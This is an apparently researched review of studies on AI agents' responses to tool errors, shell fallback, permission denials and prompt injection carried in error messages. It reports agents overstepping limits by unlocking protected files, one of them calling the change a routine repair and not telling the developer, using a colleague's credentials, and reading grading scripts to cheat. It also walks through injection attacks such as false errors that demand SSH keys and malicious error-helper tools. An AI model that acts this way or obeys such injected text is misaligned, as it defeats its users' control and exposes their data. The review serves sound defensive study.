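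Agents that had both typed tools and a shell kept using the typed tools. On TheAgentCompany, the median task took 13.5 calls, and tasks that used the shell had a median of 6 shell calls. On APEX-Agents, the corresponding figures were 11.5 and 3. A few shell calls seem to have been enough to get nearly all the benefit.

When agents had only Bash, the median shell call on APEX-Agents contained 12 lines of code, often a complete program for reading or searching documents. In another condition, agents could also save scripts in a folder for later tasks, but this didn't raise their scores. The most popular script on TheAgentCompany, which was for the file-sharing service, appeared in 122 task runs. Of the 30 scripts agents used most, 23 did a job that one of the typed tools also covered. The agents had no typed tools in this condition, so they were replacing tools they lacked rather than ones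 that had failed.

Fan and colleagues tested weaker models on two coding benchmarks, the first with 500 real software issues and the second with 89 command-line tasks. The full set of typed tools included Bash, so comparing it with Bash alone shows the effect of removing the other tools.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full set | SWE-bench Verified, Bash only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, full set | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Bash only |
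|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

For the largest Nemotron model, using only Bash also cut the cost per task by 53% on the software issues and 30% on the command-line tasks. It wrote fewer, longer commands. Mistral Medium 3.5 did far worse on the software issues with only Bash, and it never edited a file in 32.8% of those runs, compared with 1.2% with the full set of tools. On Terminal-Bench, only the smallest model's drop was statistically significant, so the two strongest models' apparent gains may be due to chance.

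Xu, Saghir and colleagues tried to hold the agents' abilities constant and change only the interface. Three models each attempted 65 software issues ten times with each of six interfaces, for 11,700 runs in total. Success rates were similar across the interfaces. If that result holds for office work, most of Bash's advantage on TheAgentCompany comes from letting the agent do things it otherwise couldn't.

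The interfaces did differ in how consistently the agents succeeded. Suppose an agent solves an issue in $c$ of $n$ attempts. The share of groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeds is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts scores 0.5 for $k = 5$ and 0.1 for $k = 9$, so even occasional failures lower the score sharply. Adding simple typed tools to Bash raised the score for $k = 9$ from 0.020 to 0.094 for Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model. The score rose from 0.266 to 0.280 for Kimi K2.5 and from 0.252 to 0.283 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

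Working only in Python was the most efficient option because the agent could put several operations into one program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 55 steps, compared with 80 in Bash. Fewer steps meant far fewer input tokens, because each step resends the conversation. But Qwen3Coder-30B became even less consistent, and its score for $k = 9$ fell to 0.002.

### Does the error text trigger the switch?

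There is very little direct evidence that the text of an error message affects whether agents turn to the shell. None of these comparisons gave agents different error texts and counted how many did so.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes a run in which an error message probably helped an agent change its method. GPT-5.4-mini had to run a script, but the testers had added an invisible character to its first line, which names the program that should run it. The agent confirmed that the script existed and was executable, but got the error "cannot execute: required file not found". It suspected the first line or Windows line endings, read the script, and successfully ran it explicitly through `bash`. This is a single successful run, and the agent was already working in a terminal, so it changed how it called the script rather than switching from a typed tool to the shell.

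Failure rates suggest that errors often don't make agents switch to the shell or their own code. Yuan and colleagues recorded how often tool calls failed on ADE-Bench (data-analytics tasks) and SWE-bench Pro (software engineering tasks). They tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, each with and without thinking (written reasoning before acting).

| Model | ADE-Bench, Bash | ADE-Bench, Edit | SWE-bench Pro, Bash | SWE-bench Pro, Edit |
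|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, thinking | 28.4% | 11.7% | 30.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemma, no thinking | 5.7% | 95.4% | 39.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen, thinking | 18.5% | 16.4% | 7.1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen, no thinking | 16.6% | 11.3% | 7.9% | under 8% |

On ADE-Bench, Gemma without thinking made 2,757 calls to the Edit tool, and 95.4% of them failed. It made 1,462 Bash calls, of which only 5.7% failed. Bash can also edit files, but the model kept retrying Edit instead of switching, and one task ran to 786 turns. With thinking, the same model made only 179 Edit calls across the benchmark. The researchers conclude that a loop of failed edits was the main cause of the very long runs.

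The table also shows that the shell isn't reliably safer. Bash failed more often than Edit in several configurations, although some of those failures may be harmless exit codes, such as the one `grep` returns when it finds no match.

Mak and colleagues found that when agents had only Bash, the next shell call after a failed one began with the same command in 76% of cases on TheAgentCompany and 56% on APEX-Agents. When agents also had typed tools, these figures fell to 59% and 36%. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that agents with an alternative give up on a failed command sooner, because the measure misses agents that check their folder and then return to the command. The researchers also say it doesn't establish that the next call was a response to the failure.

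Studies of switching between narrow tools find large differences between models. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) gave models a broken tool and a designated substitute. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3VL-235B chose the substitute in more than 77% of cases, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in fewer than 45%. GPT-4o often turned to a tool that was not a substitute, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often retried the broken one.

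When a tool fails without an error message, some models rarely switch to a backup. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) made a search tool return irrelevant paragraphs and added a working backup tool. The prompt recommended the backup when ordinary search was not useful, but described it as slower and more expensive. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched after the first useless result. By the fourth action, Qwen2.5-7B had switched on only 49% of questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%. Llama's success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main search tool worked.

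The models could generally tell that the results were useless. In the main experiments, the models whose judgements were recorded were right about 97% to 100% of a failing tool's results. Yet no model became noticeably more likely to stop using the tool as useless results accumulated. That changed only when the harness disabled the tool after the model had judged five results useless.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 92% of command-line coding agents' successful runs responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of their failed runs. Some of that gap may reflect easier tasks or clearer errors in the successful runs, and the figures don't show whether the agents fell back on the shell, wrote their own code or did something else.

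*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a tool returns either an explicit error or an empty value, and a redundant tool can do the same job. Researchers could replace the redundant tool with a shell and vary the wording of the error to test directly whether the wording makes agents switch to the shell.

### What an agent gives up by using the shell

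Falling back on the shell can let an agent finish a task, but the agent loses the checks built into the failed tool. In Fan and colleagues' harness, an agent that rewrites a file with a shell command bypasses the checks in the typed editing tools. Those tools block changes to a file that the agent hasn't read, and detect whether something else has modified it since. After an edit to a Python file, they also report syntax errors and undefined names.

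Xu, Saghir and colleagues compared the errors agents made with and without typed tools. With only Bash, Qwen3Coder-30B averaged 1.64 edits per run that broke the code and 0.96 malformed commands. When it also had typed tools, those averages fell to 0.19 and 0.01. But errors such as a nonexistent file path rose from 0.52 to 0.97 per run. The researchers think this may be because typed tools check their inputs more strictly, so mistakes that Bash would have let through now produce an error the agent can read. Stronger models made few of these errors with either interface, so the choice matters less for them.

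A shell can also hide a failure that a typed tool would have reported. If an agent chains `curl` and a program that totals expenses into one command, Bash by default reports only whether the last part succeeded. If the download fails and the program totals an empty file, the command can still count as a success. Shell agents normally chain commands, and the median call on TheAgentCompany contained four when agents had only Bash. Chaining also makes the record harder for a person to review, since a log entry with `get_expenses`, "Lisbon" and "March" is much easier to check than a 12-line program.

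Software between an agent and the shell sometimes alters the agent's command before it runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls, of which 426 failed because Bash or Python could not parse them. In 306 of those cases, the agent had written valid text that was then altered, and it received an error implying that its own command was wrong. In other cases, the agent saw no error at all. When a wrapper merged pairs of backslashes, 80.7% of the affected calls did the wrong thing without any reported error. The 306 misleading errors are under 1% of all the calls, but an agent that tries to correct a command that was already right is unlikely to find the real fault.

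The most serious loss is the tools' limits on what the agent may do. `get_expenses` can only read expense records, whereas a script with the same login can do anything that login allows. If a payment tool attaches an idempotency key to each charge, a request the agent writes itself may lack the key and charge the customer twice. While developing their experiment, Mak and colleagues also found agents using the shell to cheat. Some took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, and others read the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking the coworkers. The researchers blocked access to both before the reported runs. These agents weren't responding to a failed tool, but a shell provided for fallback gives an agent the same opportunities.

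One compromise is to let the agent write programs that can call only the approved typed tools, as in the last row of Mak and colleagues' table. The agent can then loop over records and combine results without gaining new permissions. This approach used fewer tokens than calling the tools one at a time, but it scored well below Bash. On TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of its calls succeeded. Mak and colleagues recommend these restricted programs where security or compliance rules require a fixed set of tools, and Bash alone where the operator can isolate whatever the agent runs.

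## Do agents treat a refusal as a fault to be repaired?

When an agent tries to write to a file and gets back "Permission denied", the error doesn't show whether the file lost its write permission by accident or someone removed it on purpose. The permission may have been lost when someone copied the file from another machine, in which case restoring it is routine maintenance. Or the finance team may have locked the file before an audit, in which case the agent should leave it alone.

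The agent's ability to unlock the file doesn't settle the question either, because a coding agent usually runs with its user's access to the machine and can often unlock the file whatever the reason for the lock. Xu and Wu, and Kaynar and colleagues, counted regaining access as a success in their recovery experiments, so those experiments can't show whether an agent respects a deliberate lock.

### Locked files in real coding sessions

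Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured how agents resolve this ambiguity. Capable models often recognise an invented test and change their behaviour, so the researchers started from 100 real sessions between developers and Claude Code. They cut each session partway through and had an auditor model continue it for up to three exchanges, writing both the developer's messages and the results of the agent's tool calls. The agent under test (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3) read the real history and responded to the continuation. A judge model scored only the agent's behaviour after the cut.

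In the main scenario, the developer discusses a change with the agent and then asks for it. The change requires editing a particular file, but writing to it fails with a read-only error. Nobody explains the lock or offers a way past it. The agent could investigate the cause, report the problem and stop, or ask the developer to unlock the file. The judge counted any attempt to get past the protection as a violation, even if the attempt failed or the agent admitted it afterwards.

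| What the agent did | Runs out of 100 for each model |
|---|---|
| Tried to get past a read-only error, with no rule stated | 87 to 94 |
| The same, despite a written project rule | 0 for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 13 for Kimi K3 |
| Used a colleague's credentials after the service rejected its user's | 1 to 6 |

The models generally described the read-only error as an obstacle to clear before they could finish. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly worked out that the lock was deliberate, but removed it anyway and described this as restoring a permission. It never mentioned this to the developer, who would have seen only what looked like a routine repair in the log.

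The first row shows that when a refusal was ambiguous, the models almost always carried on with the task, though asking would have taken one message. This doesn't mean that they break rules nine times out of ten, because they had seen no rule against unlocking the file. The developer had asked for a change that needed that file, and many developers would have unlocked it themselves.

To see how much of this came from the ambiguity, Lim and Neo reran the same 100 sessions with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Two of the models then stopped trying to get past the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 runs. In one, it called the rule a hard constraint and concluded that it needed to work around it. In another, it broke the rule by reflex, reread it and then left the file alone.

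A clear rule therefore prevented most of the behaviour, at least for these models. But the rule was in the project's instructions and the error message stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule would work as well there.

The credentials scenario had much lower rates. The developer asked the agent to publish some code and open a pull request. The service rejected the developer's credential, but a nearby file contained a valid one with a colleague's name on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro used the colleague's credential most often. In one run, it reasoned that switching accounts might be risky, then switched anyway. When the developer objected and asked whether the model could close the pull request, it used the colleague's account again to close it.

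A colleague's name marks the boundary much more clearly than a read-only error does, which may explain part of the difference. In some runs the agent never came across the credential, so the misuse rate among agents that found it is probably higher than 1% to 6%.

The continuations were fairly convincing. A judge comparing them with other real sessions picked them as the real one 42% of the time, and picked the sessions they came from 43% of the time. No agent in the 900 main runs said outright that it was in a test. Five wondered whether they were, and others may have suspected it without writing so. The histories came from Claude, which wasn't one of the models tested, and a model may behave differently when it continues another model's work.

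Developers have reported similar behaviour from their own monitoring. Lim and Neo quote Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes rare attempts to get around restrictions in pursuit of a user's goal, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which describes the model going beyond what the user had authorized in order to keep a task running. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, reports "excessive proactiveness" and suspects that training on long tasks causes it. Agents can also be too quick to believe that they have permission. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

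### When the agent can't remove the restriction

Lim and Neo's agents could often get past the lock. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) studied restrictions that the operating system enforces and the agent can't lift. Its test, Boundary-Bench, ran 12 agents (each a model with its harness) on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The strictest policy allowed connections only to an approved list of sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights.

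The agents received no notice of the policy. They met it only as ordinary errors, such as a bare HTTP 403 when they tried to reach a site that was not on the list. All 12 completed fewer tasks and cost more under this policy, but in very different proportions. These are the extremes:

| Agent's model | Change in success rate (points) | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 | +167.3% |
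| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 | +21.4% |

Part of the loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks have no solution that the policy permits. Without those tasks, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. A few automatic checks also penalised agents for complying. In one task, agents built the required program in a folder they were allowed to write to, but the check covered only the usual location. Correcting the check raised success on that task from 0% to 80.6%.

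The researchers then classified how runs ended on the 82 tasks that do have a permitted solution:

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Agents rarely gave up quickly under the restrictions. They kept working until time ran out or they produced something that failed the check. But the table can't show how often they reported the obstacle honestly, because "stopped early" means only that a failed run was among the shortest tenth for its task. An agent that tried for half an hour and then told the user which site it couldn't reach would be counted as having produced a wrong solution.

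Some of this persistence was useful. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks and found that nearly all the added cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling tools from source code or finding substitute data. The workarounds were legitimate, since the policy was still in force and blocked anything it did not allow. On one task, the success rate stayed at about 84% while the median cost rose 2.9-fold. On the other, success fell from 90% to 29% and the cost tripled. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so the agents were poor at recognising when to stop.

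Persistence also depended on what the policy blocked. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 refused connections, while runs that hit the limit on administrator rights averaged 1.4 refusals. A 403 error with no explanation from a website may look more like a problem with that site than a rule about all sites. Some of the repetition may also come from installation programs that try several addresses without input from the agent.

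The losses came mostly from tasks where the benchmark's own solution no longer worked. On those 32 tasks, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, while on the other 50 it barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). An operator could predict which tasks a policy will disrupt by running known solutions under it, and tell the agent about the relevant restrictions before it starts.

### What to tell an agent after blocking it

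When a harness blocks an action itself, it can return a message identifying the refusal as deliberate. Claude Code, for example, has an auto mode that checks an agent's actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user to approve each step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to treat the boundary in good faith by finding a safer path and not trying to route around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

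A safer path and a route around a block can both be described as another way to reach the same goal. To tell them apart, the agent has to understand why the harness blocked the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case that shows how a fallback can go wrong. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which would have exposed it to the whole internet. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

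In another case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began looking for other credentials without asking anyone. Auto mode is designed to block this type of action because those credentials might have been meant for different work. The agent in Lim and Neo's credentials scenario faced a similar choice.

Stopping at every denial would be simpler, but some denials are mistakes. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If these mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one in a session of $n$ harmless calls would be

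$$1 - 0.996^n$$

which is 55% for 200 calls. A harness that halted after each one would interrupt most long tasks for no good reason. By letting the agent continue, it reduces the cost of a mistake to one extra attempt.

Continuing has its own risk, because each new attempt is another chance for a harmful action to get through. In the same tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. If we again assume that attempts are independent, an agent that made three such attempts in a row would get at least one past it 43% of the time ($1 - 0.83^3$). Successive attempts at one goal are usually similar, so the true figure could be quite different, but the calculation shows why a limit on denials is needed as well as an instruction.

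According to Anthropic, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks for approval. Neither post compares the good-faith instruction with a plain denial, so the instruction's effect is unknown.

An agent that asks the user about a refusal does not have to guess the reason for it. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, does not treat denials as errors. The system's operator decides in advance how the agent should respond to a denial. In "Ask" mode, the agent tells the user which access it lacks and requests permission. Another mode lets the agent add permissions for itself, which the paper describes as insecure.

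The "Ask" mode protects the user only if the user reads the request. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% rejected a clearly dangerous command placed among ordinary ones. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing such prompts. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with code they care about. Still, an agent that asks after every denial would probably get many unconsidered approvals.

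A denial can also state the rule it enforces. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) gives examples from a system in which agents write and improve programs. When an agent tried to open the script that grades its work, the denial ended "task-executors must NOT read the evaluator script". Another denial told the agent which folder it was allowed to read, and neither message could be mistaken for a report of a broken setting.

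Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested whether explaining why a tool call was blocked helps. Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters handled simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Separate software checked every tool call against the company's policy and blocked any that broke it. In one condition, the agent learned only that the call had not run. In the other, it also learned which rule the call had broken and received a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

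| Measure | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later completed properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The explanation reduced repeated attempts and helped agents meet the missing requirement, for instance by looking up the customer first. The difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. The low completion rates for denied actions are less of a problem than they appear, because many of those actions should never have gone ahead, such as changing an order that belonged to someone else. The software also checked every new attempt, so it could prompt the agent to try again without relying on the agent to follow the rules.

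### Stopping when a permitted repair exists

An agent can also take a refusal as final when the policy would have allowed a slightly different action. GPT-6 Astra responded similarly to expired logins, and Llama-3.1-8B rarely recovered from being denied access to a file, even when it was free to change the file's permissions.

Sankar and colleagues measured how often a permitted alternative was available. After the runs, they used a program to search for a nearby call that the policy would accept for each of the 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call. It found one for 88 of them, usually within a few thousandths of a second. In 64 of the 88, the change was to send a refund to the customer's original payment method.

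The agents had made the permitted call themselves in only 22 of the 88 cases, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This doesn't prove that making the call would have helped in the other cases, since the agents that found it may have been doing better anyway. None of the 88 cases involved the largest model, so the problem may mostly affect smaller models.

Agents should sometimes stop when a tool refuses, and the wording of the refusal also affects whether they do. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) studied a search tool that refuses because it has found nothing reliable, not because a permission is missing, in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They removed the Wikipedia articles needed to answer 557 questions from the Natural Questions and HotpotQA datasets, and varied what the tool returned. The correct final answer was that the agent didn't know. The table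 shows how often Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that answer.

| What the search tool returned | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as search tools normally do | 15.6% | 40.7% |
| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 17.5% | 41.3% |
| An empty list | 25.3% | 71.7% |
| A short code meaning "no result" | 25.3% | 74.0% |
| The code and an explanation | 34.2% | 80.3% |
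| The same, plus a suggestion to search differently or answer "unknown" | 69.6% | 91.7% |

The suggestion made by far the biggest difference on Natural Questions, perhaps because it presented stopping as acceptable. The warning barely helped while the agent could still answer from the irrelevant passages.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 largely ignored the refusals. Even with the suggestion, they answered "unknown" only 5% to 7% of the time. They answered from memory instead, and got 39% of the questions right when the tool returned only the explanation. A general instruction in the system prompt worked better on them than any message from the tool, but raised the rate of "unknown" answers to only 11% to 21%. Nothing forbade answering from memory, so they weren't breaking a rule, but developers can't assume that a refusal that stops Haiku will also stop a more capable model.

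When a search tool refuses by mistake, an agent that obeys the refusal loses an answer the tool could have supplied. This never happened in the main comparison, because the researchers knew which questions had no answer in the index. A real tool has to estimate this. When the researchers tried automatic detectors set to limit false refusals, between 1% and 23% of answerable questions still triggered one, depending on the detector and the agent.

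## How can an error message carry an attacker's instructions?

Whoever writes an error message can influence the agent's next action, and that person may be an attacker. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. Error messages suit this attack because the agent reads them when it has to choose what to do next. An injected instruction also stands out less in an error message than in a weather forecast, because error messages often include advice. Nearly a third of the ordinary error messages that Xu and Wu collected contained an instruction to the reader.

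Suppose `get_expenses` returns an error saying that the agent must attach a certain file from the user's computer to get the Lisbon figures. The agent attaches the file and calls the tool again, and the tool returns the correct total. The user sees a finished task, and the log shows one error followed by a successful retry, as it would for any other recovery.

### Three routes for a false instruction

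In the simplest case, the attacker runs the server that provides the tool. *Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025) gives what may be the first public demonstration, using a calculator tool. When the agent used it to add two numbers, it returned an error with an instruction to supply the user's private SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. The agent read the key with a file tool from another server, called the calculator again with the key attached, and received the right sum. The calculator's description was harmless, so checking it would not have revealed the attack. A server can also return normal results during testing and send the false error only in real use.

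A tool that nobody has tampered with can also pass on an attacker's text. In Kosman's second demonstration, a weather tool forwarded whatever an outside weather service returned. The service was malicious and returned an HTTP 400 error containing a similar request for the key. MCP's TypeScript kit creates the same risk when it turns an exception's message into error text, because such messages often quote the input that caused the problem. For example, an expense tool that can't parse a row may quote it in the error, which puts text typed by an employee into the agent's conversation.

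The third route is a tool that offers to explain other tools' errors. Li, Liao and Cui (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, built one that asked a language model to interpret the error, as advertised, but also collected the user's prompt, the agent's instructions and data from the failed tool. Agents called it without being asked to by the user, often even when the error was easy to understand. The original error can be genuine, because it only has to give the agent a reason to seek help.

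Li and colleagues then tested 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two kits for building agents. For each one, their software generated a malicious companion tool and gave an agent suitable tasks. For 50 of the 66 tools, the agent called the companion just before or after the real tool in at least one of five attempts. The companion obtained data in 48 cases and corrupted it in 45. The attack is therefore possible with most of the tools, but because one success in five was enough, these counts don't measure how often it would succeed. They also combine several kinds of companion, such as format checkers, with no separate figure for error helpers. The attack only works if a developer has already installed the malicious tool.

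### How often agents obey a false error

The largest test of false errors is in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which ran real tools through MCP and gave ten models 65 user tasks, such as finding a scientific article. In the false-error attack, the tool never did its job and always returned an error message saying that the agent had to carry out an instruction to get the result. The instructions included copying a phone number from a private file, changing stored data, and stopping a running program. The researchers then checked the files and processes to see whether the agent had complied.

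The table compares this with two other attacks and one combination. In the impersonation attack, the tool result was presented as a new message from the user. In the description attack, the instruction was in the tool's description, which the agent reads before it calls any tool.

| Model | False error | Impersonated user | Planted description | Description and false error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
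| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.3% | 65.6% | 18.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 68.6% | 1.0% | 22.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 65.9% | 46.9% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.9% | 91.8% | 2.6% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2% | 63.9% | 0.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.9% | 34.1% | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% | 7.5% | 52.5% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 35.1% | 4.9% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.1% | 43.0% | 4.9% | 23.6% |
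| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Average | 39.2% | 45.7% | 20.2% | 52.9% |

False errors worked about twice as often as planted descriptions on average, but the results varied widely between models. GPT-5 almost never followed a false error but followed nearly half of the planted descriptions, while Qwen3 8B showed the opposite pattern.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks reinforce each other when combined. A combination gives the attacker two chances, though, so it should do better even without any reinforcement. If the two attacks succeed independently at rates $a$ and $b$, at least one succeeds with probability

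$$1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

For GPT-5 the formula predicts 49.5%, almost exactly the observed rate. Its average prediction across the ten models is about 52%, against an observed 52.9%. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini do show reinforcement, since the combination succeeded far more often than predicted. With Qwen3 8B the second instruction seems to have interfered with the first.

The benchmark also combined false errors with tricks to make the agent choose the malicious tool over a genuine one. The average success rate was 14.6% when the malicious tool had a similar name and 30.4% when its description advertised it as the best tool. These rates are lower than for the false error alone, at least partly because the agent could pick the genuine tool and never see the error. With the false error alone, the agent had no working substitute, which probably made it comply more often.

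For comparison with the 39.2%, the benchmark's attack using instructions hidden in a file retrieved by a legitimate tool succeeded 20% of the time. In another attack, tools requested an unnecessary input, the name of the agent's model, and got it 76.5% of the time. That request is much less harmful than the others, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

### Is an error more persuasive than an ordinary result?

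MCP Security Bench changed both the wording and the position of its attacks, so it can't show whether the same instruction works better in an error message. *VATS* (Patel and Pai, 2026) tested this more directly. Its agent was a developer's assistant with five tools, including code search and email. The attacker controlled the search tool and tried to get the agent to email workspace data to an outside address, placing the same instruction either in a search response that reported success or in an error message.

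| Model | In a successful result (three texts) | In an error (one text) | Across all the error texts tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 0% | 65% |
| Average | 16.7% | 50% | 46% |

Patel and Pai describe the rise from 16.7% to 50% as a threefold effect and attribute it to implicit authority. They say that a model is less sceptical when an error has prompted it to fix something. The evidence for the threefold figure is thin because it comes from one error text and three successful tool results. Two models obeyed the instructions in the error but not those in the successful results, one obeyed neither, and Qwen3-Coder obeyed only those in the successful results.

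The researchers then generated about 40 variations of the error for each model, changing things such as its urgency, its claimed authority and where the instruction appeared in the message. After one round of changes, each model had at least one version that it obeyed in every trial. But the researchers didn't refine the instructions in successful tool results in the same way, so this doesn't show that errors have an advantage either. It does show that a model's response to one false error is a poor guide to its response to another. GPT-5.5 resisted the original text but obeyed several variants, though it flagged the instruction as suspicious in 44% of the responses where it complied.

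Even a failed attack can stop an agent from completing the user's task. Qwen3-Coder abandoned the task in 88% of cases, whether or not it sent the email.

The same texts failed completely in two finished products, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, which ran two of the same models. Both products identified the instruction as an attempt to steal data. Patel and Pai credit the products' safeguards, the instruction files in the test repositories, and both agents' ability to search the code themselves, which let them ignore the failed tool's error and carry on. They warn that an agent without another way to search might not have resisted.

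In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often planted instructions work when no error message is involved. They inserted attacks into the last tool result of 200 tasks and tested nine models. Attempts to extract the user's information succeeded in 78% to 99% of cases, attempts to replace the task in 10% to 51%, and attempts to dictate part of the answer in 7% to 37%. Agents that leaked information usually completed their tasks almost as often as before, so users would have had little reason for suspicion. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o mini judged the outcomes, so the exact rates matter less than the differences between the three goals.

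### Recent models that refused every false error

A more recent paper, *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026), simulated agents that had to send an invoice, open a ticket or charge a customer. The first attempt timed out, and the error text added bad advice, such as sending the invoice to another address, using a new idempotency key or cancelling the original action. In the strongest version of the test, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5 each faced 108 malicious messages, and none attempted a forbidden action.

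For zero failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 2.7% for 108 trials. The real uncertainty is larger because the tasks and messages share templates. Retinraj also wrote the attacks by hand, without searching for versions that worked, and the task told the agent exactly how to recover from a timeout, whereas Patel and Pai searched for effective versions and told their agent only to use its best judgement. Retinraj's models are also newer, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the easier test.

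This kind of attack can succeed against an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder. In 12 earlier records that Retinraj re-examined, the model sent the invoice to the attacker's address in both attacks when it had no protection. One of these runs would have passed an ordinary test that checks only whether the customer has an invoice, because the agent had already sent the correct invoice before it sent the second one to the attacker.

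False errors may still have made one recent model less useful. When the timed-out action had never happened, the agent needed to retry it. GPT-6 Luna did so correctly in 70 of 72 cases with a neutral error and in 62 of 72 with a malicious one. This 11-point difference is weak evidence at best, since it could easily be due to chance after accounting for the shared templates. It also disappeared when the task spelled out the recovery steps. GPT-6.1 Sol showed no such difference.

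### Do more capable models resist better?

Several studies conclude that capability makes the problem worse, because a model that follows instructions well also follows an attacker's. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in tool descriptions and tested eight models on 32 cases. GPT-4o carried out the instructions in 99.7% of runs, while Qwen3 32B, the least vulnerable, did so in 72.3%. The weaker models seemed safer partly because they couldn't complete the steps the attack required. Xu and Wu also cite research in which larger models were more easily influenced by harmless sentences that looked like instructions. GPT-6 Astra fits the same pattern, since it tends to stop when an honestly suggested step is impossible.

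Those findings don't settle the matter for false errors, because Liu and colleagues tested descriptions, on models that are now old. GPT-5's results in MCP Security Bench also show that a model's resistance to attacks in one place reveals little about its resistance in another. Even within tool results, model size doesn't have a consistent effect. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the larger Llama and Qwen models leaked less information than the smaller ones, and attackers found it harder to replace the models' tasks. But attackers found it easier to dictate part of the larger models' answers, with success rates rising from 10% to 16% for Llama 3.1 and from 28% to 37% for Qwen2.5.

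Newer evidence suggests that resistance to injection differs between individual models. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) found that attacks through tool descriptions succeeded in 1.5% of cases with Claude Opus 4.8 and 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. *INFUSE* (2026) tested injection through many kinds of content and found that 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Developers therefore can't infer a model's resistance from its size, general ability or release date, and have to test it with false error messages in the setting where it will be used.

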